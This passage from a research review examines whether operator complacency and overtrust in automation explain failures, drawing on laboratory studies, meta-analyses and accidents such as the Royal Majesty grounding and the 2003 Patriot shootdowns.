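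Real operators do not know q and must estimate it from experience. An operator who starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely would, after 18 correct diagnoses in a row, estimate a 1 in 20 chance that the next one is wrong. At the costs in the example, the operator should still check. But the AutoCAMS students received €70 for completing the study, apparently however well they did, so it is unclear how much an error mattered to them. Those who skipped checks did not follow their instructions, but they may still have checked as much as was worthwhile.

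#### A benchmark for the flight simulator

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard. They first repeated the 1993 flight-simulator experiment with 24 participants and an eye tracker. People whose automation stayed 87.5% reliable throughout detected the smallest share of its failures and looked at the gauges least. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), they then calculated how an ideal operator would divide their attention among the tasks. They had a few people look at each task at fixed intervals, measured how performance suffered as the intervals grew longer, and found the division of attention that made the total loss smallest. The ideal operator would look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the tracking task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds. These figures were almost identical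 whether the automation's reliability was high or low.

By this standard, people with the constantly reliable automation looked at the gauges too little, but Bagheri and Jamieson do not conclude that they were complacent. Complacency should grow with experience of a reliable system, whereas these participants monitored more efficiently over time. By the eighth of 12 ten-minute blocks, they were dividing their attention about as well as the other participants. They still detected fewer failures, so detection rates alone would not have shown this improvement.

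An ideal operator should watch good automation as closely as bad because Bagheri and Jamieson defined loss as the share of failures missed rather than their number. Of the 16 malfunctions in each block, the better automation left two uncorrected and the worse left seven, so missing both failures with the better automation counted for as much as missing all seven with the worse. Each malfunction stayed on display for ten seconds, so catching every one required at least 60 looks per block, or 30 looks per failure with the better automation and about 9 with the worse. If every missed failure did equal harm, people with the better automation would have had less reason to look, and some of their apparent neglect might have been sensible.

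To answer Moray and Inagaki, an experiment would need to set a penalty for each check, each missed failure and each lapse in the competing tasks. Participants would have to know the aid's error rate or have a fair chance to learn it. The researchers could then calculate the best rate of checking and compare it with how often participants checked. Complacency would mean checking less often than this rate, regardless of how many failures a participant missed. AutoCAMS provides part of this standard because it specifies which readings are enough to verify a diagnosis, but it does not specify when verifying one is worth the effort.

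### Does more capable automation fail harder?

If people stop attending to work that a machine does for them, then the more work the machine does, the less prepared they should be for its failure. Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean the amount of work the machine takes over. An alarm that names the fault has a higher degree of automation than a general warning light, and one that also recommends a response has a higher degree still. A higher degree should help more when the automation is right and do more harm when it is wrong. Wickens calls this predicted trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

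In one of Wickens's examples, people steered a simulated robot arm unaided, with a line showing the recommended path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After six trials without an error, the system received the wrong coordinates and its path led into a table. People performed best with the autopilot on the normal trials and worst with it on the trial with the error. The line alone gave some of the benefit and did little harm when it was wrong, which is encouraging for diagnostic aids.

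Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 18 studies in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With higher degrees of automation, people performed better and had less to do while the automation worked, but they performed worse when it failed. Their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the system was doing, also declined. Wickens describes this decline as weak but statistically significant, and notes that its correlation with poor responses to failure need not mean that it caused them.

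Results from AutoCAMS were mixed. Of the students whose aid only named the fault, 43% accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 50% of those whose aid also recommended actions and 36% of those whose aid carried them out. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real difference, but these figures show no trend in the predicted direction. But students with the most automated aid did accept diagnoses faster, and they more often skipped the control actions needed to verify the hardest faults.

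Few participants in the meta-analysis did such work for a living. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) therefore tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected harm to performance after failures did not appear. They concluded that the lumberjack effect had little to offer designers of automation for complex workplaces, having already questioned in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* whether models of this kind give those designers useful guidance.

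Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. The automation guided crews through test procedures and kept working when a valve in the plant failed. More capable assistance could well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The experimenters measured situation awareness by asking which readings were important, not what their current values were. Each version of the experiment had only eight crews. The crews' ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did rise with the degree of automation.

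The point about the valve is decisive because the disputed claim is about what people do when their automation misleads them. Jamieson and Skraaning's result still usefully suggests that more automation need not make professionals worse at handling faults in the plant, but it does not show whether the same crews would have noticed a wrong instruction. The reply offers no evidence from such crews either, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect remains unproven in complex workplaces.

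An experiment on air traffic control, which Wickens also describes, comes closer. Its 48 participants, all with some experience of the work, used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a series of good recommendations, the aid gave one that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. Participants resolved fewer conflicts on that trial, but those with an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes did much better than those without one. The experiment did not include failures of a less automated aid, so it cannot show that more automation makes failures worse. It also cannot show that participants without the extra display were inattentive, since they had no easy view of the altitudes that would have exposed the error. It suggests that designers can reduce the harm from wrong advice by making the evidence against it easier to see, without first making operators trust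 the aid less.

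## The objection that overtrust and complacency are labels, not causes

If a clearer display can stop people from following wrong advice without changing how much they trust the aid, their trust may not have been the cause. Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study accidents and people's work with complex technology, have raised this kind of doubt since 2002. Dekker and Woods began by criticising designers who divide work between people and machines by listing what each does better. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) then argued that terms used in the field, such as "complacency", their main example, are folk models, everyday explanations that pass for scientific ones.

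Dekker and Hollnagel complain that these terms replace one label with another, when researchers should be breaking a large idea into parts they can measure. Suppose an investigator explains a missed warning by complacency, complacency by overconfidence, and overconfidence by too much trust. We still don't know how often the operator looked at the display or what else they were doing. The explanation also can't be proved false if operators are called complacent whenever they miss a failure and only then, because no observation could count against complacency as the cause. And because the terms are vague, people apply them to situations very different from those in which researchers first used them.

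These faults matter most after an accident. Investigators know how events ended, so they know which of the many readings mattered, and a crew member who did not look at it appears careless. "Overtrust" then seems to be the cause, although the missed reading may be the only evidence for it.

Dekker and Hollnagel want researchers to focus less on states of mind, which can only be inferred, and more on what people do. The AutoCAMS experiments come close to this by counting the readings that participants opened before accepting a diagnosis.

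### The reply and its sequels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, defended the three constructs in their title. They pointed to many experiments that measured these constructs through questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals, and to computer models that supplement the measurements. They argued that the constructs help to predict performance but are distinct from it, and that evidence can refute claims about them. For example, a measure of trust could distinguish a nurse who believes an alert from one who, like Beebe, acts on it without believing it.

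This is a good reply for laboratory research. Claims about trust can be shown to be false, as Muir's own experiments did with her account of how trust in a machine develops. But complacency, the objection's main example in 2004, is not one of the three constructs that Parasuraman and colleagues set out to defend. A valid measure of trust is also useful only where someone has applied it, and nobody measures a ship's officer's trust just before an accident.

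Dekker and three other colleagues responded in 2010 with a paper on the field's "epistemological self-confidence", which moved the dispute from how much evidence there is to what that evidence can establish. They questioned the assumption that the constructs name something real that researchers have merely discovered. That is a fair philosophical doubt, but researchers can make progress without resolving it. For example, they can test whether people's ratings of their trust in an aid one day predict how often they check it the next.

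Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, widened the criticism to the whole discipline. They argue that it treats people as unreliable machine parts and uses training, procedures, design and automation to reduce variation in their work. In their view, systems work only because people vary their work to handle situations that designers did not foresee. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish "work-as-imagined", how people suppose a job is done, from "work-as-done". They recommend asking workers why their way of working makes sense to them.

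The 2024 paper neither returns to trust or complacency nor answers the 2008 reply. It is also open to one of the objections Dekker and Hollnagel made twenty years earlier. They hold that work-as-done will always differ from work-as-imagined. If the difference exists on every voyage, it cannot by itself explain why one ship ran aground.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna separated about an hour into the voyage. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed. These estimates did not account for the wind and current, which were pushing the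 ship west.

The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions, and the map on the main console showed the ship on its route.

Another alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS was using dead reckoning, both estimates relied on the same compass and speed log, so they matched while both became steadily less accurate. After about 33 hours (Lee and See say 24), the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, some 17 miles off its route. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

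The officers had several ways to discover the error:

| Available check | What it would have revealed | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| **GPS screen** | That the receiver had lost the satellites | Copied the coordinates but did not notice the letters |
| **Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system** | The ship's true position | Did not compare it properly with the GPS |
| **Depth sounder** | Much shallower water than expected | Left its alarm set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
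| **Radar at a range of 12 miles** | Nantucket | Used the 6-mile range on the last watch |
| **Lights and buoys** | That the ship was outside the shipping lanes | Did not confirm one buoy by eye, missed the next and ignored unfamiliar lights |

They had more than a day to compare the two navigation systems. Lookouts reported the first of the lights nearly two hours before the grounding, and a correctly set depth alarm might have given 40 minutes' warning.

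The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance" on the automation first among the probable causes. It also blamed poor training, the design of the equipment and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It was more tentative about the officers' state of mind, concluding that they "may have believed" the GPS was reliable enough to make a second source unnecessary. It cited laboratory research to support this, including the 1993 experiment in which volunteers watched simulated engine gauges. Critics of folk models would object to applying findings about those volunteers to the ship's officers, whose trust nobody had measured.

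Much of the crew's behaviour can be explained without excessive trust. The GPS screen was in the chart room behind the main console, where an officer on watch would probably not have heard the chirps. The installer had not connected the receiver to a louder external alarm. The officers had often seen "SOL" and "DR" during brief losses of signal, which usually made the map jump about and set off the autopilot's alarm. It was therefore reasonable, though mistaken, for them to expect a GPS fault to be obvious. The second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and had received three weeks of training on the job, with no simulator and no test.

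The ship's position checks illustrate the difference between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. The master required the officers to plot the ship's position on a chart every hour, apparently as a check on the automation. But they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart reproduced its error. Company rules required a position check at least every 30 minutes without specifying how to make it. An officer could have conscientiously carried out every required check without detecting the error.

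Hindsight also makes the chief officer look more careless than he was. He expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the time, bearing and distance he expected. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. He should have told the master that he hadn't identified it, but the evidence he had did favour the position shown on the map.

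Equipment design explains the second officer's conduct less well. Lookouts told him about high red lights, which ships in the lanes do not normally see, and he did nothing. He failed to find the next buoy but told the master that he had seen it. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought that the radar might have missed the buoy. His testimony is better evidence of over-reliance than the grounding, because it describes how he weighed the display against what he saw, or failed to see, outside. However, by the time he testified, he had reason to make his decision sound sensible. Confidence in the GPS also does not explain why he misled the master about the buoy.

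### The Patriot shootings

US forces used the Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, against ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Because these two shootdowns made up 18% of all engagements, an Army general asked the U.S. Army Research Laboratory to study human performance.

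The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed the supposed missile coming straight at them. Their main check was identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The crew used it, but the Tornado didn't answer because its IFF equipment had failed.

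The Patriot crew had less than a minute to decide and were monitoring up to 50 radar tracks, according to FlightGlobal. The Cove puts the time from classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes, including the missile's flight. The crew of the Royal Majesty had a working second source for more than a day and hardly used it, whereas the Patriot crew used theirs and it misled them.

The British inquiry found several causes. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) lists the IFF failure and the software's broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. The Cove says these criteria covered missiles from all over the world. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* adds firing doctrine, crew training, the rules of engagement, aircraft routing and the fact that the battery was operating on its own. US investigators found that the crew had followed procedures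 and was not negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that ten days later, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. The centre's operators believed they had to respond quickly and ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack to prepare to launch. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the published summary of the investigation did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the aircraft. Operators at all three sites could have trusted the system too much, but a shared technical fault or shared training would explain more simply why they made the same mistake.

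The Defense Science Board does mention trust. It found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software", which would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine genuine ones. The board also said IFF performed very poorly, and poor communications could leave a battery almost alone. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

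Operators trained to trust software may come to view it favourably, or may simply learn to fire when it reports a threat. In the second case, a sceptical operator who followed the training would have fired too. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training. The case for these changes does not depend on which kind of training the operators received. The board also warned that there was often too little data to identify the exact causes.

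The day before it destroyed the Tornado, the same battery successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile. The crew may have been just as ready to believe the software then, but nobody called that overtrust, because knowing the outcome changes what we call the behaviour.

### What would make the claim testable

To test whether a crew trusted an aid too much, investigators need evidence of trust other than the error they want to explain. Knowing about the accident would now affect the crew's answers, but investigators could ask officers on similar ships, before telling them about the accident, how often the GPS fails and how they would find out. Investigators would also need to study voyages that ended safely. If officers compared the GPS with Loran-C just as rarely on those voyages, their habit left the ship vulnerable, but the broken cable explains why it went aground on this voyage rather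 than an earlier one.

Calling reliance "too much" also requires a standard for how often to check, as Moray and Inagaki argued about complacency. Suppose comparing the two navigation systems takes two minutes an hour, or 82 minutes over the 41-hour voyage, and an officer's time costs $50 an hour. The comparisons then cost about $68 per voyage. At $7 million per grounding, they are worth making if they prevent one in about 100,000 voyages. By this standard the officers checked too little even if the GPS was extremely reliable, so the NTSB could defend its charge of over-reliance without knowing that the voyage would end in a grounding. The calculation covers only what the officers did, not whether they did it out of trust, habit or poor training.

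A standard for the Patriot crews is harder to set, because it depends on how bad it is to shoot down a friendly aircraft compared with letting a missile through, and on the chance that the threat is real. That chance varies with the type of threat. The Defense Science Board's summary lists nine enemy ballistic missiles but mentions no enemy anti-radiation missiles, so the software may have been reliable when it reported the first type and nearly worthless when it reported the second. The battery's success the day before would have been little help to its crew in judging the symbol they saw that night.

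Only an experiment could show whether trust was the cause. Researchers could expose half of a group of experienced officers to silent GPS failures, then test the whole group in a simulator where the GPS fails silently. Some officers in each half would get the original display, with its chirps and small letters, and others an alarm that sounds until someone turns it off. If trust matters, officers who have seen silent failures should trust the GPS less, compare it with Loran-C more often and discover the drift sooner, even with the original display. If they trust the GPS less but still miss the drift as often as the others, and only the alarm helps, then too much trust doesn't explain the error.

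Researchers could record how much Patriot crews trust the software, then give them a minute to respond to an apparent missile that does not answer IFF. If sceptical and trusting crews fire equally often, the time limit and the rules probably matter more than trust. If sceptical crews hold fire more often, researchers would also need to test them with real threats, since those crews may spare friendly aircraft only by letting more missiles through.

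## Does reported trust predict who relies on an aid?

Accident investigators seldom know how much a crew trusted its equipment, but laboratory researchers can ask participants how much they trust an aid and count how often they follow it. If trust guides reliance, people who report more trust should generally rely on the aid more. If reliance depends mainly on evidence, attention or workload, as in the rival accounts, trust ratings should be poor predictors of who follows an aid.

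### A weak correlation across people

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both trust and dependence. They describe the average correlation across people as "quite low" and conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. According to Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the correlation was not statistically significant.

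An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, gives the average correlation as .15 in its results and .13 in its discussion. The 25 correlations it lists average .15 when weighted equally and about .16 when larger samples count for more, so the exact figure matters little. At .15, differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If trust and reliance both follow bell curves, about 55% of people with above-average trust will rely on the aid more than average, compared with 50% if trust made no difference.

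The correlations range from −.23 to .71, and eight of them are negative. The highest, from one of Muir and Moray's pasteurisation experiments, is based on six people and has a 95% confidence interval from −.24 to .97. The three from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, which produced their equation for trust over time, are −.23, −.18 and −.17. That experiment had 18 participants, too few to distinguish any of these three correlations from zero. The experiments that launched the trust view provide little evidence that the most trusting operators used automation most.

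The review's average could be too high or too low. Patton notes that one paper reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance on silence but gave no figure for the non-significant one with compliance, and omissions of this kind inflate an average. The average could also be too low, because participants in the same condition of an experiment usually have the same aid. This removes one of the main reasons for their trust to differ, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the two quantities hardly varies.

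Trust and reliance do rise together when the aids differ in reliability. Patton and Wickens found that greater reliability had about twice as large an effect on trust ratings as on reliance, with each effect measured relative to the spread of the scores. The smaller effect on reliance fits the finding of McCarley's group that people respond too little to an aid's accuracy, and Lee and See's view that trust is only one of several influences on reliance.

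A few studies have found a stronger link across people. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, 72 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with an aid that was right about seven times in eight when it recommended a turn. Trust and compliance correlated at .45, one of the higher figures in Patton's list, but this still left nearly 80% of the variation in compliance unexplained. At the end, the students answered five questions, including whether they had followed the aid's advice. If that answer counted towards the trust score, the correlation is partly between what the students did and what they remembered doing.

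Drzakowski (2005) gave 253 students the option of using an automatic screener while they searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. Students who trusted the screener more used it more. This result deserves some weight because the study was fairly large and participants had a real choice. However, the students' self-confidence had no significant effect on use, whereas Lee and Moray's second equation weights self-confidence and trust equally.

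### Trust and monitoring

If the attention account is right, trust should be more closely related to checking than to agreement. Patton reports an average correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring, so people who trusted more tended to monitor less. Trust would then explain about 10% of the variation in monitoring. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

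The figure rests on only three correlations, from two papers with 41 participants between them. It also leaves out an experiment by Pak and colleagues, in which 45 people could look up further information before they accepted or rejected an aid's suggestion. In that experiment, people who trusted the aid more also tended to look up more information (r = .35). Including it weakens the average correlation to −.14. Patton excluded it because opening and reading information takes more effort than a glance. But a nurse who wants to verify an alert usually has to open a chart, so the excluded experiment may be more relevant to many diagnostic aids.

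Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust*, combined three experiments that had recorded where people looked. They measured trust based on the automation's performance, process and purpose, the three grounds that Lee and See distinguish. People with more performance-based trust looked at the automated task less often. Trust based on process or purpose was not reliably related to where they looked.

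Performance-based trust is hard to tell apart from a belief that the automation works well, which is reason enough to look for other evidence. The result therefore supports the idea that beliefs about an aid direct attention, but it does not show that an attitude is also needed.

When their workload is heavy, people can also trust automation less without monitoring it more. In an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues that Patton reviews, people under a heavier workload trusted the automation less but also looked at the automated task less. They may have had no attention to spare.

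### Army aviators and rail signallers

Most of these participants were students or other volunteers, who may have had little reason to care whether the aid was right. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, instead tested 17 US Army aviators, who had flown about 2,200 hours on average. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators simultaneously tracked a target, managed resources, handled communications and monitored a system. They could hand any task to automation at will, or accept a prompt to do so when their performance dropped. They rated their general tendency to trust automation beforehand and their trust in this automation after each trial.

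Neither rating predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted a prompt. Their use of automation varied greatly with the type of task. In the 68 trials, they handed over resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt their workload was high. Similarly, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI advice.

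The sample is too small to rule out a role for trust. With one score for each of 17 people, a study will miss a true correlation of .45 more than half the time, and has less than one chance in ten of detecting one of .15. The effect of task type was easier to test because every aviator did all four tasks. Ranes and colleagues also varied the automation's reliability between 70% and 90%, which had no detectable effect on use. The aviators may not have noticed the difference in five-minute trials, in which case they had little reason to trust the automation more or less.

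A field study of British rail signallers gives more support to the view that reported trust predicts reliance. The 21 signallers, all men, each had at least five years' experience of Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which sets train routes from the timetable. Signallers supervise ARS and can set a route themselves or stop it from acting on a section of track. Every five seconds for 90 minutes, an observer noted what each signaller was doing, then asked him to rate 19 statements about the system, including "I trust ARS".

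The signallers spent between 1% and 19% of their time intervening. The researchers compared signallers who had worked at the same workstation at the same time of day, so that differences in traffic would not distort the results. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted the system, understood how it worked and could rely on it. The signallers' answers had no detectable relation to how much they monitored the system.

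The main comparison involved only 13 signallers. With 19 statements and three kinds of activity, there were 57 possible comparisons. About three should reach significance by chance, but nine did. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all nine, though it is a more likely explanation than it looks because a signaller who agrees with one favourable statement tends to agree with others.

Trust may not be what reduced the interventions. Signallers who understand the system can predict what it will do, which may both make them intervene less and lead them to trust it. The researchers observed one signaller twice at the same workstation. He intervened far more on one day than on the other, although trains reportedly ran smoothly on both, and a stable level of trust cannot explain that difference. Overall trust was also no higher than neutral on average, yet a signaller chose not to use the system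 at all in just one of the 24 sessions.

The signallers and the aviators both worked with automation that mostly carries out tasks, so neither study shows directly how people respond to a diagnosis they must accept or reject.

### How trust might link false alarms to compliance

Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, argue that trust plays a role provided that the operator faces an obvious choice about whether to depend on the system and the decision involves some risk. The risk condition follows from Lee and See's definition, in which trust requires vulnerability. If Chancey and colleagues are right, averaging all the available studies will understate the role of trust, because participants in many of them had little to lose.

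They tested the idea with 88 people who flew a simulated aircraft while a second system sent them signals. Each participant used the signalling system at both 90% and 60% reliability. For some, its errors were mostly false alarms, and for others, mostly misses. Half were in a high-risk condition and half in a low-risk one. More false alarms reduced compliance, and trust mediated this effect, meaning the data were consistent with false alarms lowering trust and lower trust reducing compliance. Trust did not mediate the effect of misses on how much participants relied on the system's silence.

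When Chancey and colleagues analysed the grounds of trust separately, trust in the system's purpose linked false alarms to compliance only in the high-risk group. Chancey's dissertation on the same experiment, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), adds that the damage from false alarms seemed to start with trust in how well the system works, then spread to trust in how it works and what it is for.

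#### What a mediation analysis can show

A simple mediation analysis multiplies two quantities:

indirect effect = a × b

Here *a* is the effect of false alarms on trust, and *b* is the relationship between trust and compliance when the false-alarm rate is held constant. Because the experimenters controlled the false alarms, *a* is good evidence that false alarms affect trust. But they only measured trust, so *b* is a correlation and may have other explanations. For example, people who hear the same alarms may differ in how accurate they think the alarms are. If those estimates shape both trust and compliance, as the weighing account suggests, their effect on compliance will appear in the analysis as an effect of trust.

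Measuring trust earlier solves part of the problem. *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics* (2015) reports a similar task in which 44 people rated their trust halfway through, so their later responses could not have caused the ratings. Trust partly mediated the effect of reliability on how often they agreed with the system, but not on how quickly they reacted. An estimate of the system's reliability formed during the first half could still have influenced both the rating and the later responses.

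In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010), 56 participants ran part of a simulated chemical plant with an alarm whose positive predictive value was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. They could not check the alarms, and they earned a bonus for good performance. After practising, they estimated how often the alarms had been right and rated their trust in them.

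Their estimates correlated with how often they responded to alarms at .65. Trust correlated with responding at .35, and with the estimates at .30. These three figures are enough to work out how much of the relationship between estimates and responses could run through trust:

b = (.35 − .65 × .30) ÷ (1 − .30²) = .17

indirect effect = .30 × .17 = .05

Trust could therefore mediate only about .05 of the total effect of .65. Wiczorek and Manzey found no significant mediation and concluded that participants had mostly considered which response would have the highest payoff. This favours the weighing account, at least for people who have a clear payoff and cannot investigate an alarm. Chancey's result may differ because the risk was greater, or because that analysis had no separate measure of participants' estimates.

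To isolate the effect of trust, an experimenter would have to change trust without changing what people believe about the aid's accuracy. This is difficult because most things that make an aid seem trustworthy also make it seem accurate.

### What trust scales measure

Wiczorek and Manzey's participants trusted alarms that were right half the time less than alarms that were right one time in ten. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings mainly reflected how predictable the alarms were. An alarm that is nearly always false is predictable, so an operator can confidently ignore it. An operator who uses "trust" to mean predictability will report a fair amount of it but rarely comply. This weakens the correlation, but it is not evidence about trust in Lee and See's sense.

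Other questionnaires have problems too. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), Kohn and colleagues say that researchers new to the field often write their own questions without validating them, and that some popular scales may be flawed. The most widely cited scale is a 12-item checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Changing the components of such a scale can easily undermine its validation, according to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025).

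Even sound trust scales may measure different things. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared Jian's checklist with a scale developed by Chancey's group in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, and found that the two measured different constructs. The Army researchers used Jian's checklist, whereas Chancey and colleagues asked about performance, process and purpose. The two studies may therefore not contradict each other, even though only one found that trust mattered.

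Inconsistent labels for the same measure add to the confusion. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of people checking facts with AI help, reports a correlation of .425 between participants' "subjective trust" and their agreement with the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same figure but calls the measure "subjective reliance". A reader who saw only the second paper could easily miss that the figure is evidence about trust.

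Imprecise measurement lowers a correlation by a predictable amount. If each measure has a consistency between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (no noise), then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of trust measure × consistency of reliance measure)

If both measures have a consistency of 0.7, an observed correlation of .15 implies a true one of .21. If both have a consistency of only 0.5, the true correlation is .30, and trust still explains only 9% of the variation in reliance. Measurement noise could therefore make a moderate relationship look this weak, but is unlikely to do so for a strong one.

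Some researchers avoid questionnaires by treating reliance itself as a measure of trust. Studies that do this are circular as evidence that trust leads to reliance. Patton gives several examples, including the experiment in which Spain and Bliss described an aid as advanced or obsolete. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that AI researchers sometimes call acceptance of advice "demonstrated trust", and *How Can I Trust You?* mentions the term "trust behavior". Even Ranes and colleagues describe automation use as "behavioral trust", although it had no detectable relation to the trust their aviators reported.

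### Changes within one person

The trust view is mainly about what happens when an operator's trust changes. A correlation across people measures whether operators who trust the aid more also rely on it more, and it can have the opposite sign from the effect of a change in one operator's trust. Suppose three operators use an aid that improves every month. The table shows each operator's trust on a scale from 1 to 10 and how often they follow the aid.

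| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator A** | 2, follows 70% | 3, follows 80% | 4, follows 90% | 3, follows 80% |
| **Operator B** | 4, follows 50% | 5, follows 60% | 6, follows 70% | 5, follows 60% |
| **Operator C** | 6, follows 30% | 7, follows 40% | 8, follows 50% | 7, follows 40% |

When an operator's trust rises by one point, they follow the aid 10 percentage points more often, but the operator with the highest average trust relies on the aid least. Trust and reliance have a correlation of 1 within each operator, −1 across the three operators' averages, and −.60 when all nine observations are pooled. Operator A might be a trainee who doubts the aid but has even less confidence in their own judgement, while C might be an expert who trusts the aid but trusts themselves more.

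Lee and Moray's second equation has a separate bias term for each operator, so it can fit the data well even if trust and use are unrelated across people.

Conversely, trust and reliance could correlate across people, as they did among Drzakowski's students, even if raising someone's trust had no effect on what they did. Some people may give high ratings on any scale and also agree with most advice. A trust questionnaire would help a hospital identify nurses who are likely to over-rely on an alert only if the correlation across people were strong, and the evidence gives little reason to use one for this. To learn whether a nurse will respond differently once she trusts the alert more, the hospital needs evidence of changes within a person.

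Pooling can mislead in real data as well. In *Show me the evidence*, trust and agreement were positively correlated overall but negatively correlated within each of the three groups (−.35, −.17 and −.35), which saw different kinds of explanation or none. This is mathematically possible only if the groups differed greatly. If group differences explained equal shares of the variation in trust and in agreement, each share would have to be more than half. An effect that large would be surprising, so the figures are worth checking for an error before anyone draws conclusions from them.

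Holland and colleagues came closer to measuring changes within a person, since each participant rated their trust 31 times. Participants switched to the aid's answer slightly more often when it was more reliable, but their average trust did not change with reliability. If trust had caused the change in switching, it should have changed too. This is evidence against the trust view in a task without feedback. However, Holland and colleagues compared group averages and did not test whether each participant switched more when their own trust was higher.

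## Do false alarms and misses damage one trust or two?

Trust ratings may predict behaviour poorly partly because one rating has to cover both an aid's alarms and its silences. Joachim Meyer distinguished between the two in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Students doing a simulated production task partly adjusted their responses to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to warnings that were not valid at all. Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, compliance with its alarms and "reliance", which here meant only reliance on its silence.

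### What predictive values imply

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer used the example of a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot's compliance with the warning should depend only on its positive predictive value (the probability that there is ice when it sounds), and reliance on its silence should depend only on its negative predictive value (the probability that there is no ice when it is silent).

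False alarms seem likely to reduce compliance, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect, but misses can reduce both compliance and reliance on silence. Take the earlier example of an aid that monitors 1,000 cases, catches 45 of 50 faults and raises 95 false alarms. If its false alarms double, the share of its alarms that are right falls from 32% to 19%, while its silences remain more than 99% correct. If instead it misses 25 faults rather than 5, its silences go from 99.4% to 97.2% correct, but the share of its alarms that are right also falls, to 21%, because it raises fewer true alarms and still raises 95 false ones. When faults are rare, even a perfectly rational operator should therefore comply less with an aid that misses more. A fair test of Meyer's proposal has to change one predictive value and hold the other constant.

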